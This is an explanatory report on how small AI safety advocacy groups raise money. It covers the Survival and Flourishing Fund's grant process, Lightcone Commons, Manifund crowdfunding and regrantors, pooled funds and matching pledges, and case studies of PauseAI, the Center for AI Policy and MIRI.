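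A Speculation Grant gets money to a group before the main round ends, but its other purpose, screening applications for the evaluators, may matter more. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one. A group that no Speculator funds can still apply, but evaluators probably won't consider its application.

The fund treats the early money as an advance. A group receives the difference if the main round's recommendation is larger than the advance, and keeps the whole advance if it is smaller. In 2025, the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety bills, kept $520,000 in Speculation Grants even though its main-round recommendation was only $383,000. The fund had already paid out about $6.7 million in Speculation Grants by the time it announced its 2025 results.

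### What the 2025 round paid for

SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in its 2025 round, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. About $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The remaining $3 million or so went to causes including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

The table shows eight groups from the fund's published list that work mainly on public opinion, company conduct or law. The early grants were Speculation Grants, and the matching money depended on the group raising funds elsewhere.

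| Group | Main work | Recommended | Early grant | Matching money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and policy advocacy | $1,635,000 | $200,000 | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Campaign to halt work on superintelligence | $1,607,000 | $215,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $772,000 | $285,000 | None |
| Encode | Campaigns and state bills | $516,000 | $234,000 | None |
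| Center for Humane Technology | Public campaigns on technology's harms | $468,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Secure AI Project | State bills | $383,000 | $520,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Watchdog | $371,000 | $170,000 | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal advocacy | $150,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

These recommendations total about $5.9 million, or 17% of the round. That share depends on a judgement about which organisations to count. Adding six policy think tanks that also advise governments, including the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($565,000), would raise it to about 26%.

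The fund does support advocacy, but the money went mostly to professional groups with contacts among legislators. PauseAI, ControlAI and The Midas Project aren't on the list. The fund doesn't publish the names of failed applicants, so any of the three may not have applied. PauseAI US titled its funding appeal on Manifund "SFF main round did us dirty!" after its 2024 application failed.

Apart from the early $215,000, MIRI's grant was a matching pledge, a promise by Tallinn to add to what other donors gave. MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025 to collect the full amount. Across the whole round, $9.7 million came with conditions of this kind, more than a quarter of the total.

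Applicants chose whether to accept a matching pledge, and at what rate. The funder adds between 25 cents and $4 to each dollar a group raises elsewhere, depending on the rate. Choosing a pledge improved a group's score in the software, because the calculation took account of the outside money the pledge would attract. The fund hopes pledges will make groups less dependent on it. That's a sensible aim for a group with many supporters, but a new group with few donors takes a real risk if it accepts a pledge to improve its score.

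The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also recommends grants to other donors, beyond what Tallinn was willing to pay for. A group that evaluators liked can use these recommendations to seek money elsewhere, but they don't help a group that no evaluator championed.

### The 2026 round and the Freedom Track

The 2026 main round was nearly twice as large, at $63.13 million across 115 grants. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding it, making it the fund's first round with more than one funder. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz supplied the rest. The average grant rose from about $390,000 to $549,000.

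The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated a total of $14–28 million for the round. Its estimates are usually low, and the total never fell below the estimate in the eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024 listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Applicants can reasonably treat the estimate as a minimum for the round, but it doesn't help them predict the size of their own grants.

*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Liron Shapira, 2026) describes a grant round with three panels. Shapira was one of six evaluators on the Main Track. The Freedom Track had three evaluators, who looked for ways to prevent concentrations of authority and protect individual liberty. The Fairness Track also had three, who looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power.

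| Panel | Evaluators | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | 3 | $31.22 million |
| Main Track | 6 | $13.49 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Simulated | $10.40 million |

The organisers had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million and the Main Track $10–20 million, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026). Freedom Track evaluators ended up directing an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for Main Track evaluators.

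The half of the money that came through the Freedom Track did not necessarily go to projects about freedom, because evaluators on every track considered all the applications that were guaranteed a place. Similarly, in 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The track totals mostly reflect how heavily the funders relied on particular evaluators and how much those evaluators wanted to fund. An applicant's chances could depend far more on impressing the right three evaluators than on which track they selected on the form.

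### What went wrong in 2026

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the rounds. On 9 September, three weeks before SFC announced the results, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also refused to process some grants that the evaluators recommended.

SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it handles, and it may object to a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a group of outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. The panel had no decision-making power, but early messages to evaluators and Speculators had described it as able to approve or veto grants. Ashkie took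 responsibility for that mistake.

SFC's power to object works as a veto at the end of a process whose main attraction is that sceptics can't block a grant. In the worked example, this would be like Carl funding the protest network and the people running the software then declining to send the money. There is still a decent argument for some check of this kind, because one enthusiast can otherwise get a project funded even if every other evaluator thinks it is dangerous.

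Another problem is that the advisers may compete with the applicants for money. SFC sought organisations active in the same areas as the applicants because they know the work. Nine took part, and only four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. The first three were on the fund's 2025 list of recommended grants. SFC shows the evaluators how many opinions were positive or negative but keeps each organisation's answer confidential. This lets advisers be frank, but it makes a biased opinion hard for an applicant to challenge.

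Controversial advocacy seems especially likely to be refused a grant. A group that blocks a company's entrance is more likely to provoke a dispute about harm than one that writes software. SFC has also ruled out work that it expects to inflame public debate about AI. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more "chaos", which is when campaigners are likely to be busiest.

### How Lightcone Commons changes the design

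Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets many more donors use the S-process. Oliver Habryka announced it for Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong. Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own, or choose groups directly. They don't have to commit money in advance, according to Lightcone Commons, and those who like the same group share the cost.

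Applying is also easier. The form has four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics, and applicants can edit their answers after they submit. The platform also imports applications from Manifund, so a group can sometimes reach these funders without filling in another long form. Some invited people, called direct grantors, can make grants immediately. The next round pays them back from the first money it allots to the same project. This resembles a Speculation Grant, but without a separate programme to manage.

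Funders pay 5% on top of their grants for the service, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. An evaluator who guides $5 million earns $100,000. This pay should lead to more careful reading than the hurried work Mowshowitz describes. It also rewards evaluators for being popular with donors, who may not always follow the best advice.

Lightcone Commons first expected its opening round to distribute $15–25 million. Manifund reports that the expected total had risen to about $45 million by 1 November. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. The platform had published no results by 1 November, but announced later that month that it had settled the grants.

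The larger change may be speed. Habryka hopes to run a round every month from early 2027 and to cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. A group that just missed out could then reapply almost immediately instead of waiting a year.

A group that failed to impress evaluators in one round may well face some of them again on a second platform, though. The platform's fifteen confirmed evaluators include Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who also evaluated applications for the 2025 Survival and Flourishing round. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund the platform.

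### What this means for a small group's budget

Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the results came out on 30 September, more than five months later. A group with six months of money left at the deadline would have had about three weeks' worth left when it heard. It couldn't safely have offered anyone a job in the meantime, and it might have had to warn its existing staff that their jobs were at risk.

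A recommendation does not guarantee a grant. The fund warns that it may not complete some recommended grants if the paperwork is too difficult or takes Tallinn too long. In the two weeks after the announcement, it reduced the 2026 total by about $1.4 million and publicly withdrew one recommendation.

The S-process can produce a grant of any size, but a group usually gets nothing unless at least one evaluator champions it. With that support, it can get more than it spends in a year. PauseAI US, for example, spent far less in all of 2024 than the average 2025 grant. A group of that size needs two budgets before a round, one for growing and one for laying people off.

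A grant one year doesn't guarantee another the next, because the evaluators can change, and so can the funders' trust in them. Three evaluators accounted for almost all of Encode's 2025 recommendation, so Encode could lose a large part of its income if one or two of them left the panel, even if its work didn't change.

A group can reduce this risk by asking for a Speculation Grant early, also applying to Lightcone Commons, and keeping enough savings to survive a rejection. But it is hard to save when most of a small budget goes to salaries. A group that accepts a matching pledge also has to find other donors before the deadline, often while waiting for decisions from other funders.

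## How do crowdfunding and small donations work?

An advocacy group that can't wait months for a grant round can ask individuals for money directly. Some groups post a proposal on a crowdfunding site, and others put a donation form on their own website. Individuals can also give to a pooled fund, which collects money from many people and lets experts choose the recipients.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a crowdfunding site where proposals, donations and comments are public. An applicant describes the plan, the budget, the team and how the project might fail, then sets a funding goal and a minimum. The applicant receives the money only if pledges reach the minimum, the applicant signs a grant agreement and Manifund approves the project. If pledges don't reach the minimum, donors get their money back.

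The minimum is meant to stop people paying for a project that can't go ahead, but applicants can set it very low. In his proposal *Evitable*, David Krueger, an AI professor, sought $1.5 million for a non-profit that would rally the public against the race to build superintelligence, and he set the minimum at $1,000. That was reasonable because he expected money from elsewhere, but it gave donors almost no assurance that he would raise the rest. With 31 days left, three people had pledged a total of $5,182, including $5,000 from one of Manifund's regrantors.

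### One project from proposal to payment

PauseAI US turned to Manifund in November 2024, after the Survival and Flourishing Fund rejected its application, because it had only enough money to last until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024). Holly Elmore hadn't expected the rejection after the organisation had received several Speculation Grants.

In its proposal, PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to keep going until the middle of 2025. It budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, up to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for running costs. It planned a protest every quarter, leafleting every month and at least two lobbying events by the summer.

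Donors then questioned Elmore on the page. Michael Dickens asked whether he should give to PauseAI US or the Dutch PauseAI foundation. Elmore recommended her own group and admitted she was biased. She pointed out that PauseAI US had three full-time employees, including a dedicated lobbyist, while the Dutch foundation had no full-time staff and its leader also ran a company.

Chen approved the project, and PauseAI US received twelve gifts totalling $100,000. Manifund paid out $94,150 after the first ten gifts and $5,850 after the last two. The total was two-thirds of the goal and about a third of a year's budget.

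One gift of $90,000 made up most of the money. It almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, who commented that he had given one bitcoin. He estimated that giving it through Manifund let him donate about 32% more than if he had sold it and paid British capital gains tax. The other eleven gifts totalled $10,000, with a median of $400.

Manifund was also PauseAI US's fiscal sponsor, because the group didn't yet have charitable status. Chen said Manifund charged 5% of every gift the group received, whether or not it came through the page. On $100,000, the fee would be $5,000, half of what the eleven smaller donors gave. Other projects on the site paid no fee at the time, though Manifund often asked large donors to add 5% for its running costs. Neel Nanda, a researcher who makes grants through the site, warned that charging small donors would discourage gifts without raising much money.

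PauseAI US closed the project once it had its own charitable status, and moved to other platforms to save on fees. It later cut all ties with Manifund for hiring Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, and served a prison sentence over the FTX fraud. Chen and Carol (2026) announced the hire in September in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*. "Carol" is the name Ellison had been using at work. Chen wrote that Ellison had admitted her faults and deserved a chance to contribute again.

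FTX's bankruptcy has also led it to sue Manifund and a related company for at least $1,508,000, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Donations to a sponsored project legally go to the sponsor, so a sponsored group has reason to follow its sponsor's lawsuits as well as its fees.

### Regrantors and what they fund

A lot of the money on Manifund comes from its regrantors. Manifund gives each of them a budget of at least $100,000, which they usually give out in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund sought between $2 million and $5 million for the 2026 programme, and it asks donors to the programme to contribute 5% to its operating budget.

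The argument for regranting is that people notice opportunities in their own field that a foundation would miss, and can fund them without a committee's approval. Manifund's best evidence is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged into an organisation that won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its "stake" would now be worth $7.6 million, more than it has spent on regranting in total.

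This is decent evidence that regrantors can spot a group that a larger funder will later want to support. It doesn't show how much good the group did, and Manifund chose the example after it knew the result. None of the six successes Manifund describes is a campaign group. Five are research projects, and the other is ChinaTalk, a media outlet that covers China and technology.

Manifund reports $7.05 million for about 167 projects in 2026, up to 1 November. It doesn't break this down by type of work, so its data don't show what share went to advocacy. Much of the money wasn't crowdfunding in the ordinary sense, because $2.77 million (39%) came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the large funders.

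The regrantors' choices are easier to classify, because Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists each grant. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million. Only $15,000, less than 1% of the total, clearly went to campaigning: $5,000 for Evitable and $10,000 for an effort to build support for an AI treaty between the United States and China.

A broader definition that included two films, a musical and several online video projects about AI risk, which received roughly $133,000, would raise the share to about 7%. Adding a journalism centre and a blogging fellowship would bring it to about 12%. By contrast, Forethought, a research group, received $365,000 on its own.

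The list doesn't show whether regrantors turned campaigners down or whether few campaigners applied. But several regrantors work at AI companies, and Manifund wants more such employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets. A group that protests outside those companies may find few sympathetic regrantors.

### grantmaking.ai and the Falcon Fund

*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes two problems with applying for small grants: applicants have to explain the same project repeatedly to different funders, and outsiders can't tell which projects already have enough money. To address these problems, it proposes a public database of projects, aimed particularly at work too small or too new for the large funders.

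Its first grant round, in 2026, had $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Three Manifund regrantors were the initial reviewers, and Manifund handled the payments, according to *Find funding fast*. Groups with a proposal already on Manifund could import it with one click.

The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million. An easy application form saves a group time but also attracts more competitors. The organisers have announced no second round.

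Manifund launched the Falcon Fund in April 2026. It is an animal welfare fund rather than a source of money for AI safety groups, though it has a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals. Regrantor Marcus Abramovitch runs it without a salary, aims to decide within a week, and makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. Manifund takes 5% for overheads.

The fund's list of ideas includes tests of whether AI models condone harm to animals, and a watchdog to track how factory farms use AI. The watchdog would count as advocacy, but a group campaigning to pause AI would have to explain how a pause would help animals. The fund initially hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May. By late September it had given away $140,000 in five grants.

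### Appeals on general donation tools

Groups with their own supporters can use general fundraising tools instead of a specialist site. Donorbox supplies donation forms, and Every.org hosts fundraising pages for charities. Neither brings in regrantors who know the field, so the group has to find nearly all its donors itself.

In December 2025, PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. In the weeks before Christmas, it posted short videos about its volunteers and said that a stipend lets someone who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends lead a local chapter. Any surplus would go to PauseAI's microgrants, which are typically below €2,000.

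After Christmas, the PauseAI donation page showed €10,607.84 from 46 donations. Several supporters had promised to match gifts until the appeal reached its target, but the page doesn't make clear whether the total includes their money. If so, the appeal raised half its target, enough for five of the ten volunteers it aimed to fund. Otherwise, the match would have roughly doubled the money and paid for all ten.

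A separate PauseAI US appeal on Every.org sought $10,000 for contact-management software made for advocacy groups. The group's volunteers had to go through several steps to phone their representatives, then record each call in an online form. The software would put the calling tool on the group's own website and log calls automatically. The $10,000 would pay for two years, the shortest contract available. Nine supporters had given $6,375.

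| Appeal | Tool | Goal | Raised | Gifts or donors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US, running costs | Manifund | $150,000 | $100,000 (67%) | 12 gifts | $8,333 |
| PauseAI US, software | Every.org | $10,000 | $6,375 (64%) | 9 donors | $708 |
| PauseAI, stipends | Donorbox | €21,000 | €10,608 (51%), perhaps before matching | 46 gifts | €231 |
| Evitable, launch costs | Manifund | $1,500,000 | $5,182 (0.3%), with a month left | 3 pledges | $1,727 |

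Missing the funding target matters more for some purchases than for others. A group that raises half the stipend money can still pay half the volunteers, but a group that raises 64% of the price of a two-year software contract has to find the rest elsewhere or leave the money unspent.

Recurring donations suit stipends and salaries better than a single appeal does. A hundred people giving €17.50 a month would cover all ten PauseAI stipends. Supporters can cancel at any time, but they rarely all cancel in the same month, so the group gets some warning of a fall in income.

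### Pooled funds

Donors who don't want to compare AI safety organisations themselves can give to a pooled fund, which chooses for them. Longview Philanthropy ran one, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which covered AI, biological and nuclear risks. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Some of the grants paid for policy work, including talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control.

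The fund could combine hundreds of small donations into a grant large enough to hire several people. Its staff could spend far longer on each decision than an individual donor would, and could act within days if something urgent came up.

Ordinary donors couldn't contribute to everything Longview funds. The public fund supported what Longview calls "legible" work, whose value outsiders can readily understand. Donors giving more than $100,000 could use private funds, which don't publish their reports and so can support riskier or confidential projects. A new protest group would probably have struggled to qualify for the public fund.

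On its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview Philanthropy explains that it is closing the fund because a public fund takes sustained attention and it considers itself better at advising major donors. The fund has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. The decision is understandable, since one major donor can give more than the fund's 2,171 donors combined. People with recurring gifts will have to choose another recipient. Longview suggests Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but hasn't evaluated it in depth.

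### When a matching pledge adds money

Organisations with a matching donor commonly tell supporters that the match doubles the effect of their gifts, as PauseAI did. Whether it does depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money.

Suppose a supporter gives €100 and a matching donor adds €100. The supporter's gift has added €200 if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money, but only €100 if the donor would have given it to the group anyway. When the supporter isn't sure, the expected addition is €100 + €100 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the group would have received the matching money regardless. If *p* is 80%, the expected addition is €120.

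The simplest way to check whether a matching pledge depends on other donations is to ask what happens to any unclaimed money. PauseAI doesn't explain this in its appeal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are more clearly conditional, because a group loses part of the money if it doesn't raise enough elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn also made his initial $10 million offer to Lightcone Commons conditional on $10 million from other funders.

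Even if a matching donor really will withhold the money when a group misses its target, the match may only change which AI safety groups receive it. If Tallinn keeps $100,000 for this reason, he may well give it to another AI safety group the following year. The match therefore benefits a donor who cares about AI safety as a whole much less than one who cares about that particular group.

A small gift can also cause a large funder to give less. Giving What We Can acknowledges on its *Longview Philanthropy* page that major funders will often respond to the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. It sees this as good because those funders can then support other projects. But a donor who wanted to fund advocacy may in effect have funded whatever the large funder supports instead.

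Small gifts probably make the most difference at groups that large funders won't support, because no large funder would cut its grant in response. This favours protest groups over established policy organisations, if the donor thinks the protests are worthwhile.

Some donation matches depend on the number of donors as well as the amount given. One method is quadratic funding, which *Why self-fund your regranting* lists among Manifund's past experiments. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. One gift of $100 gets no match, because the square root of 100 is 10 and 10 squared is 100. Four gifts of $25 count as (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400, so the matching pool adds $300.

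Quadratic funding would suit a group with many small supporters, because the matching money depends on how many people donate as well as how much they give. It also gives people a reason to split one large gift between several friends or fake accounts, so the organisers have to check who the donors are. The matching pool is usually too small to pay the full amount set by the formula, so each project gets a proportion of it.

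### What small donors can and can't offer

Speed is the clearest advantage. Manifund can wire money less than three days after a regrantor decides, while applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round waited more than five months. For a group with only enough money for a few weeks of salaries, $5,000 now may be worth more than a much larger grant in the autumn.

Small gifts can also make a group more independent, but only if there are enough of them. Losing any one of its typical stipend donors would barely affect PauseAI. But PauseAI US got 90% of its Manifund money from one person, so that campaign left it about as dependent on a single donor as many grants would have. Elmore argues in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that small gifts are especially useful to a political group like hers, because many of the usual charitable sources exclude it.

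Having many donors can also be a sign that people care about a cause. Jason, a contributor to the Manifund project, increased his gift because PauseAI US was ahead of the other existential-risk groups in a vote on the Effective Altruism Forum. He saw the votes as a sign of broad support that complemented the large gifts. However, the voters were already interested in effective altruism, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

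Nine software donors or 46 stipend gifts are too few to impress many politicians. PauseAI US reports prompting more than 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers, which is better evidence of support. These took supporters' time rather than their money, and they reached legislators directly.

The main drawback of small gifts is the work needed to raise them. PauseAI US budgeted $260,000 a year for three full-time employees, or about $7,200 a month each. A month of one employee's time on the software appeal would have cost more than the $6,375 the appeal raised. The appeal is a single web page, so it probably took much less time, but even a week would have cost about a quarter of the money raised. Card fees take a further share, which is why PauseAI asks people giving €1,000 or more to use a bank transfer.

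Income from appeals is also erratic. PauseAI raised a year's stipend money in one month, and PauseAI US's largest gift depended on the price of bitcoin. Large funders aren't necessarily steadier. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of money tied up in AI. He asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher if anything. Gifts from people outside the industry could help a group through such a crash.

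Small donors also have little reason to investigate. Someone giving €231 can't sensibly spend two days reading budgets and calling references. Mowshowitz advises people making small gifts to do only as much checking as the amount justifies, especially if they would otherwise give nothing.

Public comments let donors share some of the work of evaluating a group. When Dickens asked about the two PauseAI groups, the answer included details that neither had put in a brochure, and other prospective donors could read it. But the answer came from the director of one of the groups, and a donor with little time had no easy way to check whether PauseAI US was the better run of the two.

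## What do the finances of individual groups show?

Most of what outsiders know about a small advocacy group's money comes from its own fundraising appeals. Tax returns appear a year or more late, and the smallest British companies can file accounts that leave out their income. Appeals are more current, but groups write them to persuade donors, so the figures are worth checking against other public sources.

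### PauseAI and the cost of a payroll

PauseAI, the Dutch foundation, had about four months of money left when it appealed to donors in mid-2026. Writing for the group in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes warned that its funds would run out in October. They wanted at least $300,000 a year to keep the executive team in place and pay for two conferences for organisers.

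One source puts PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, for a network with national groups in more than 15 countries. *PauseAI*, an entry in the online reference work Longterm Wiki, lists donations of about €715,000 (roughly $830,000) up to December 2025.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. A group that received $830,000 and spent $600,000 should have about $230,000 left, but four months at PauseAI's survival budget costs only $100,000. That leaves about $130,000 unexplained, and any gifts PauseAI received in 2026 would widen the gap. Da Rui and Fournes don't explain the difference. The donor total may include pledges that donors hadn't yet paid. The $600,000 may leave out money that PauseAI passed on to other groups, or it may be a rough number that nobody updated.

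PauseAI has depended heavily on one funder. According to second-hand summaries of its donor list, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave it €422,961, all in 2025. If that's right, FLI supplied about 59% of what PauseAI had raised by the end of that year. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing".

PauseAI has also become more expensive to run because it hired an executive team and several country organisers after a change of leadership in December 2025. Its earlier savings of about €90,000 would now last about four months. Having employees also makes it more dependent on steady funding, since volunteers can keep meeting when the money runs out.

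Even so, the accounts leave out a lot of unpaid work. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without a salary, mostly building its French group. PauseAI US budgeted an average of about $87,000 per employee for 2025. At that rate, his two years would have cost about $173,000, nearly 30% of the $600,000. PauseAI is cheap partly because some people could afford to work for nothing, and donors can't assume that the next ten organisers will also work unpaid.

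With about $1 million a year, PauseAI would add two regional organisers, a policy director, an operations director and the fundraising director. With $3.5 million, it would have five regional organisers and run its first paid campaigns. More immediately, it needed to raise the first $300,000, and it isn't clear whether it did so before October.

### PauseAI UK after its main funder stopped paying

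PauseAI's funding shortage also affected its national groups. PauseAI had paid all of PauseAI UK's staff costs and other expenses, about £100,000 a year, but could continue only until mid-2026. It was also moving to a federation in which each national group is a separate legal entity and raises its own money. PauseAI UK therefore had to find new donors while its parent organisation was also looking for them.

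PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community, enough to cover less than seven weeks of its usual spending. The group said it had around three months left at minimal spending. If the £13,000 was all it had, it was planning to spend about £4,300 a month, roughly half its usual amount.

A small group can sometimes run at half cost because its staff aren't relying on it for a full career. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, is also studying for a PhD at Oxford, and he volunteered for two and a half years before the group paid him. But running at half cost leaves little money for new hires, which Miller thinks the group urgently needs.

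Partly for that reason, PauseAI UK has agreed to accept donations from people who want to stay publicly anonymous. Miller would have preferred to publish every donation, but much of the available money was offered on condition of anonymity. A group with a year's savings could have turned that money down and waited. Under PauseAI UK's policy, donors giving more than £10,000 must explain where the money came from and declare any major financial interest in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the donation. These checks are sensible, but outsiders have to trust the board to carry them out.

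PauseAI France is in a better position, with more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first self-sustaining chapter, but they don't give its budget, so it's hard to tell whether membership fees cover most of its costs or only a small part.

### How close PauseAI US came to running out

PauseAI US had less than two months of money left when the Survival and Flourishing Fund turned it down in the fund's 2024 main round. The group had recently hired a director of operations, its third full-time employee.

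PauseAI US's tax return for 2024 shows no sign of the emergency. Income exceeded spending by about $39,000, enough to cover nearly seven weeks of the group's planned 2025 spending of about $300,000. But the group raised $100,000 through its appeal on Manifund. If all of that counted as 2024 income, the group would have finished the year about $61,000 short without it, and the single gift of one bitcoin, worth $90,000, would make up 31% of the year's income.

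The $100,000 covered about four months of the 2025 budget. It gave the group time to get its own charitable status and look for larger donors. FLI's later grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US equalled about eight months of spending at the 2025 rate.

Before the organisation existed, individual donations that let Holly Elmore leave her job and a grant from Lightspeed, a fast-grants programme, kept the work going, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

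The American and Dutch groups are legally separate and have different leaders, but their donors overlap. FLI appears to have funded both. Greg Colbourn, who almost certainly gave the bitcoin, wrote that he intended to give a similar amount to the Dutch foundation. If FLI or Colbourn lost interest in a pause, both groups would suffer.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 after its income collapsed. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the funding problem that May in the first of six planned posts, most of them about why donors should spend more on advocacy.

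CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, for a team of ten. At that rate, it would have spent PauseAI's three-year budget in four and a half months. Nearly all of CAIP's costs were salaries and health insurance, with about 3% going to events, 2% to office space and 2% to other administration.

Money seemed easy to find in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. He hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them, and the team reached its full size in January 2025.

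Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe unsuccessfully approached Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. By his account, none could give him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money.

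Having several large donors did not protect CAIP, probably because AI safety funders talk to each other and rely on some of the same advisers. If several of the funders behind its eight refusals had heard the same doubts from the same people, CAIP had lost the confidence of a much smaller group than the number of refusals suggests. The problem was also hard to fix, because Green-Lowe couldn't answer criticisms that nobody would tell him.

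CAIP had about $150,000 left when he published his appeal. That was enough to operate until the end of May, with the remainder going on unused holiday pay and an orderly closure. He had five remaining hopes, and the timing was poor for most of them:

| Possible source | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Very competitive, with a decision due in June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Payment unlikely before September or October |
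| Siegel Foundation | Early talks only, with any money arriving near the end of the year |
| A private donor | Pledge was for a new partner charity, which was waiting for approval from the US tax authority |
| Manifund | Money for one project on chemical and biological risks, competing with dozens of others |

Even generous grants from all five would barely have covered CAIP's costs for the rest of the year. Individuals could give up to $10,000 on its website, but CAIP would have needed more than 13 gifts of that size to pay for one month.

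Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink CAIP. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he argued that they needed policy experts, organisers and a communications director to support them. When CAIP tried to do without some of these roles, congressional staff asked questions it couldn't answer well, such as which part of the public it represented. It also tried offering lower pay, but found that the candidates had "serious and obvious problems".

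CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, so it could have operated with a smaller team, though not as well. By May it was too late to make that change, because dismissing half the team would have made $150,000 last only about two months instead of one.

Green-Lowe denied that bad planning caused the crisis, arguing that the team's size had seemed modest given the money available in 2024. This is only partly convincing, because six-figure gifts that take half an hour to obtain can also disappear quickly, and CAIP committed itself to ten salaries without any guaranteed income. A former employee later said CAIP's mistakes included hiring too fast and putting people in roles that didn't suit them. Two founding members left early. Funders may have noticed these problems but not wanted to spell them out.

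By the time of the appeal, some staff at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) were already looking for other jobs, with Green-Lowe's encouragement. He expected to have to replace several of them even if the money arrived, so the funding shortage had damaged CAIP before it closed. *AI Policy Weekly #77*, an issue of CAIP's newsletter, described the work the team was finishing in its last normal week, including an estimate of what its model law would cost government and business.

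Other work couldn't be finished in a week. CAIP had submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills and was still following them up. It was preparing to lobby for a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and it hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. A successor can reuse a model law, but it would have to rebuild most of the relationships CAIP had formed through 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years.

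### How MIRI raised money before it needed it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about two decades mainly on technical research before it turned to warning the public and governments about superintelligence. This change put its income at risk. At the end of 2024, MIRI didn't know how many of the funders who backed its research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work (MIRI, 2024).

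MIRI projected that it would end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, which implies that it expected to spend a little under $8 million a year. It generally aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve.

A year later, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019. It aimed to raise $6 million by 31 December and promised that a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million (MIRI, 2025). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

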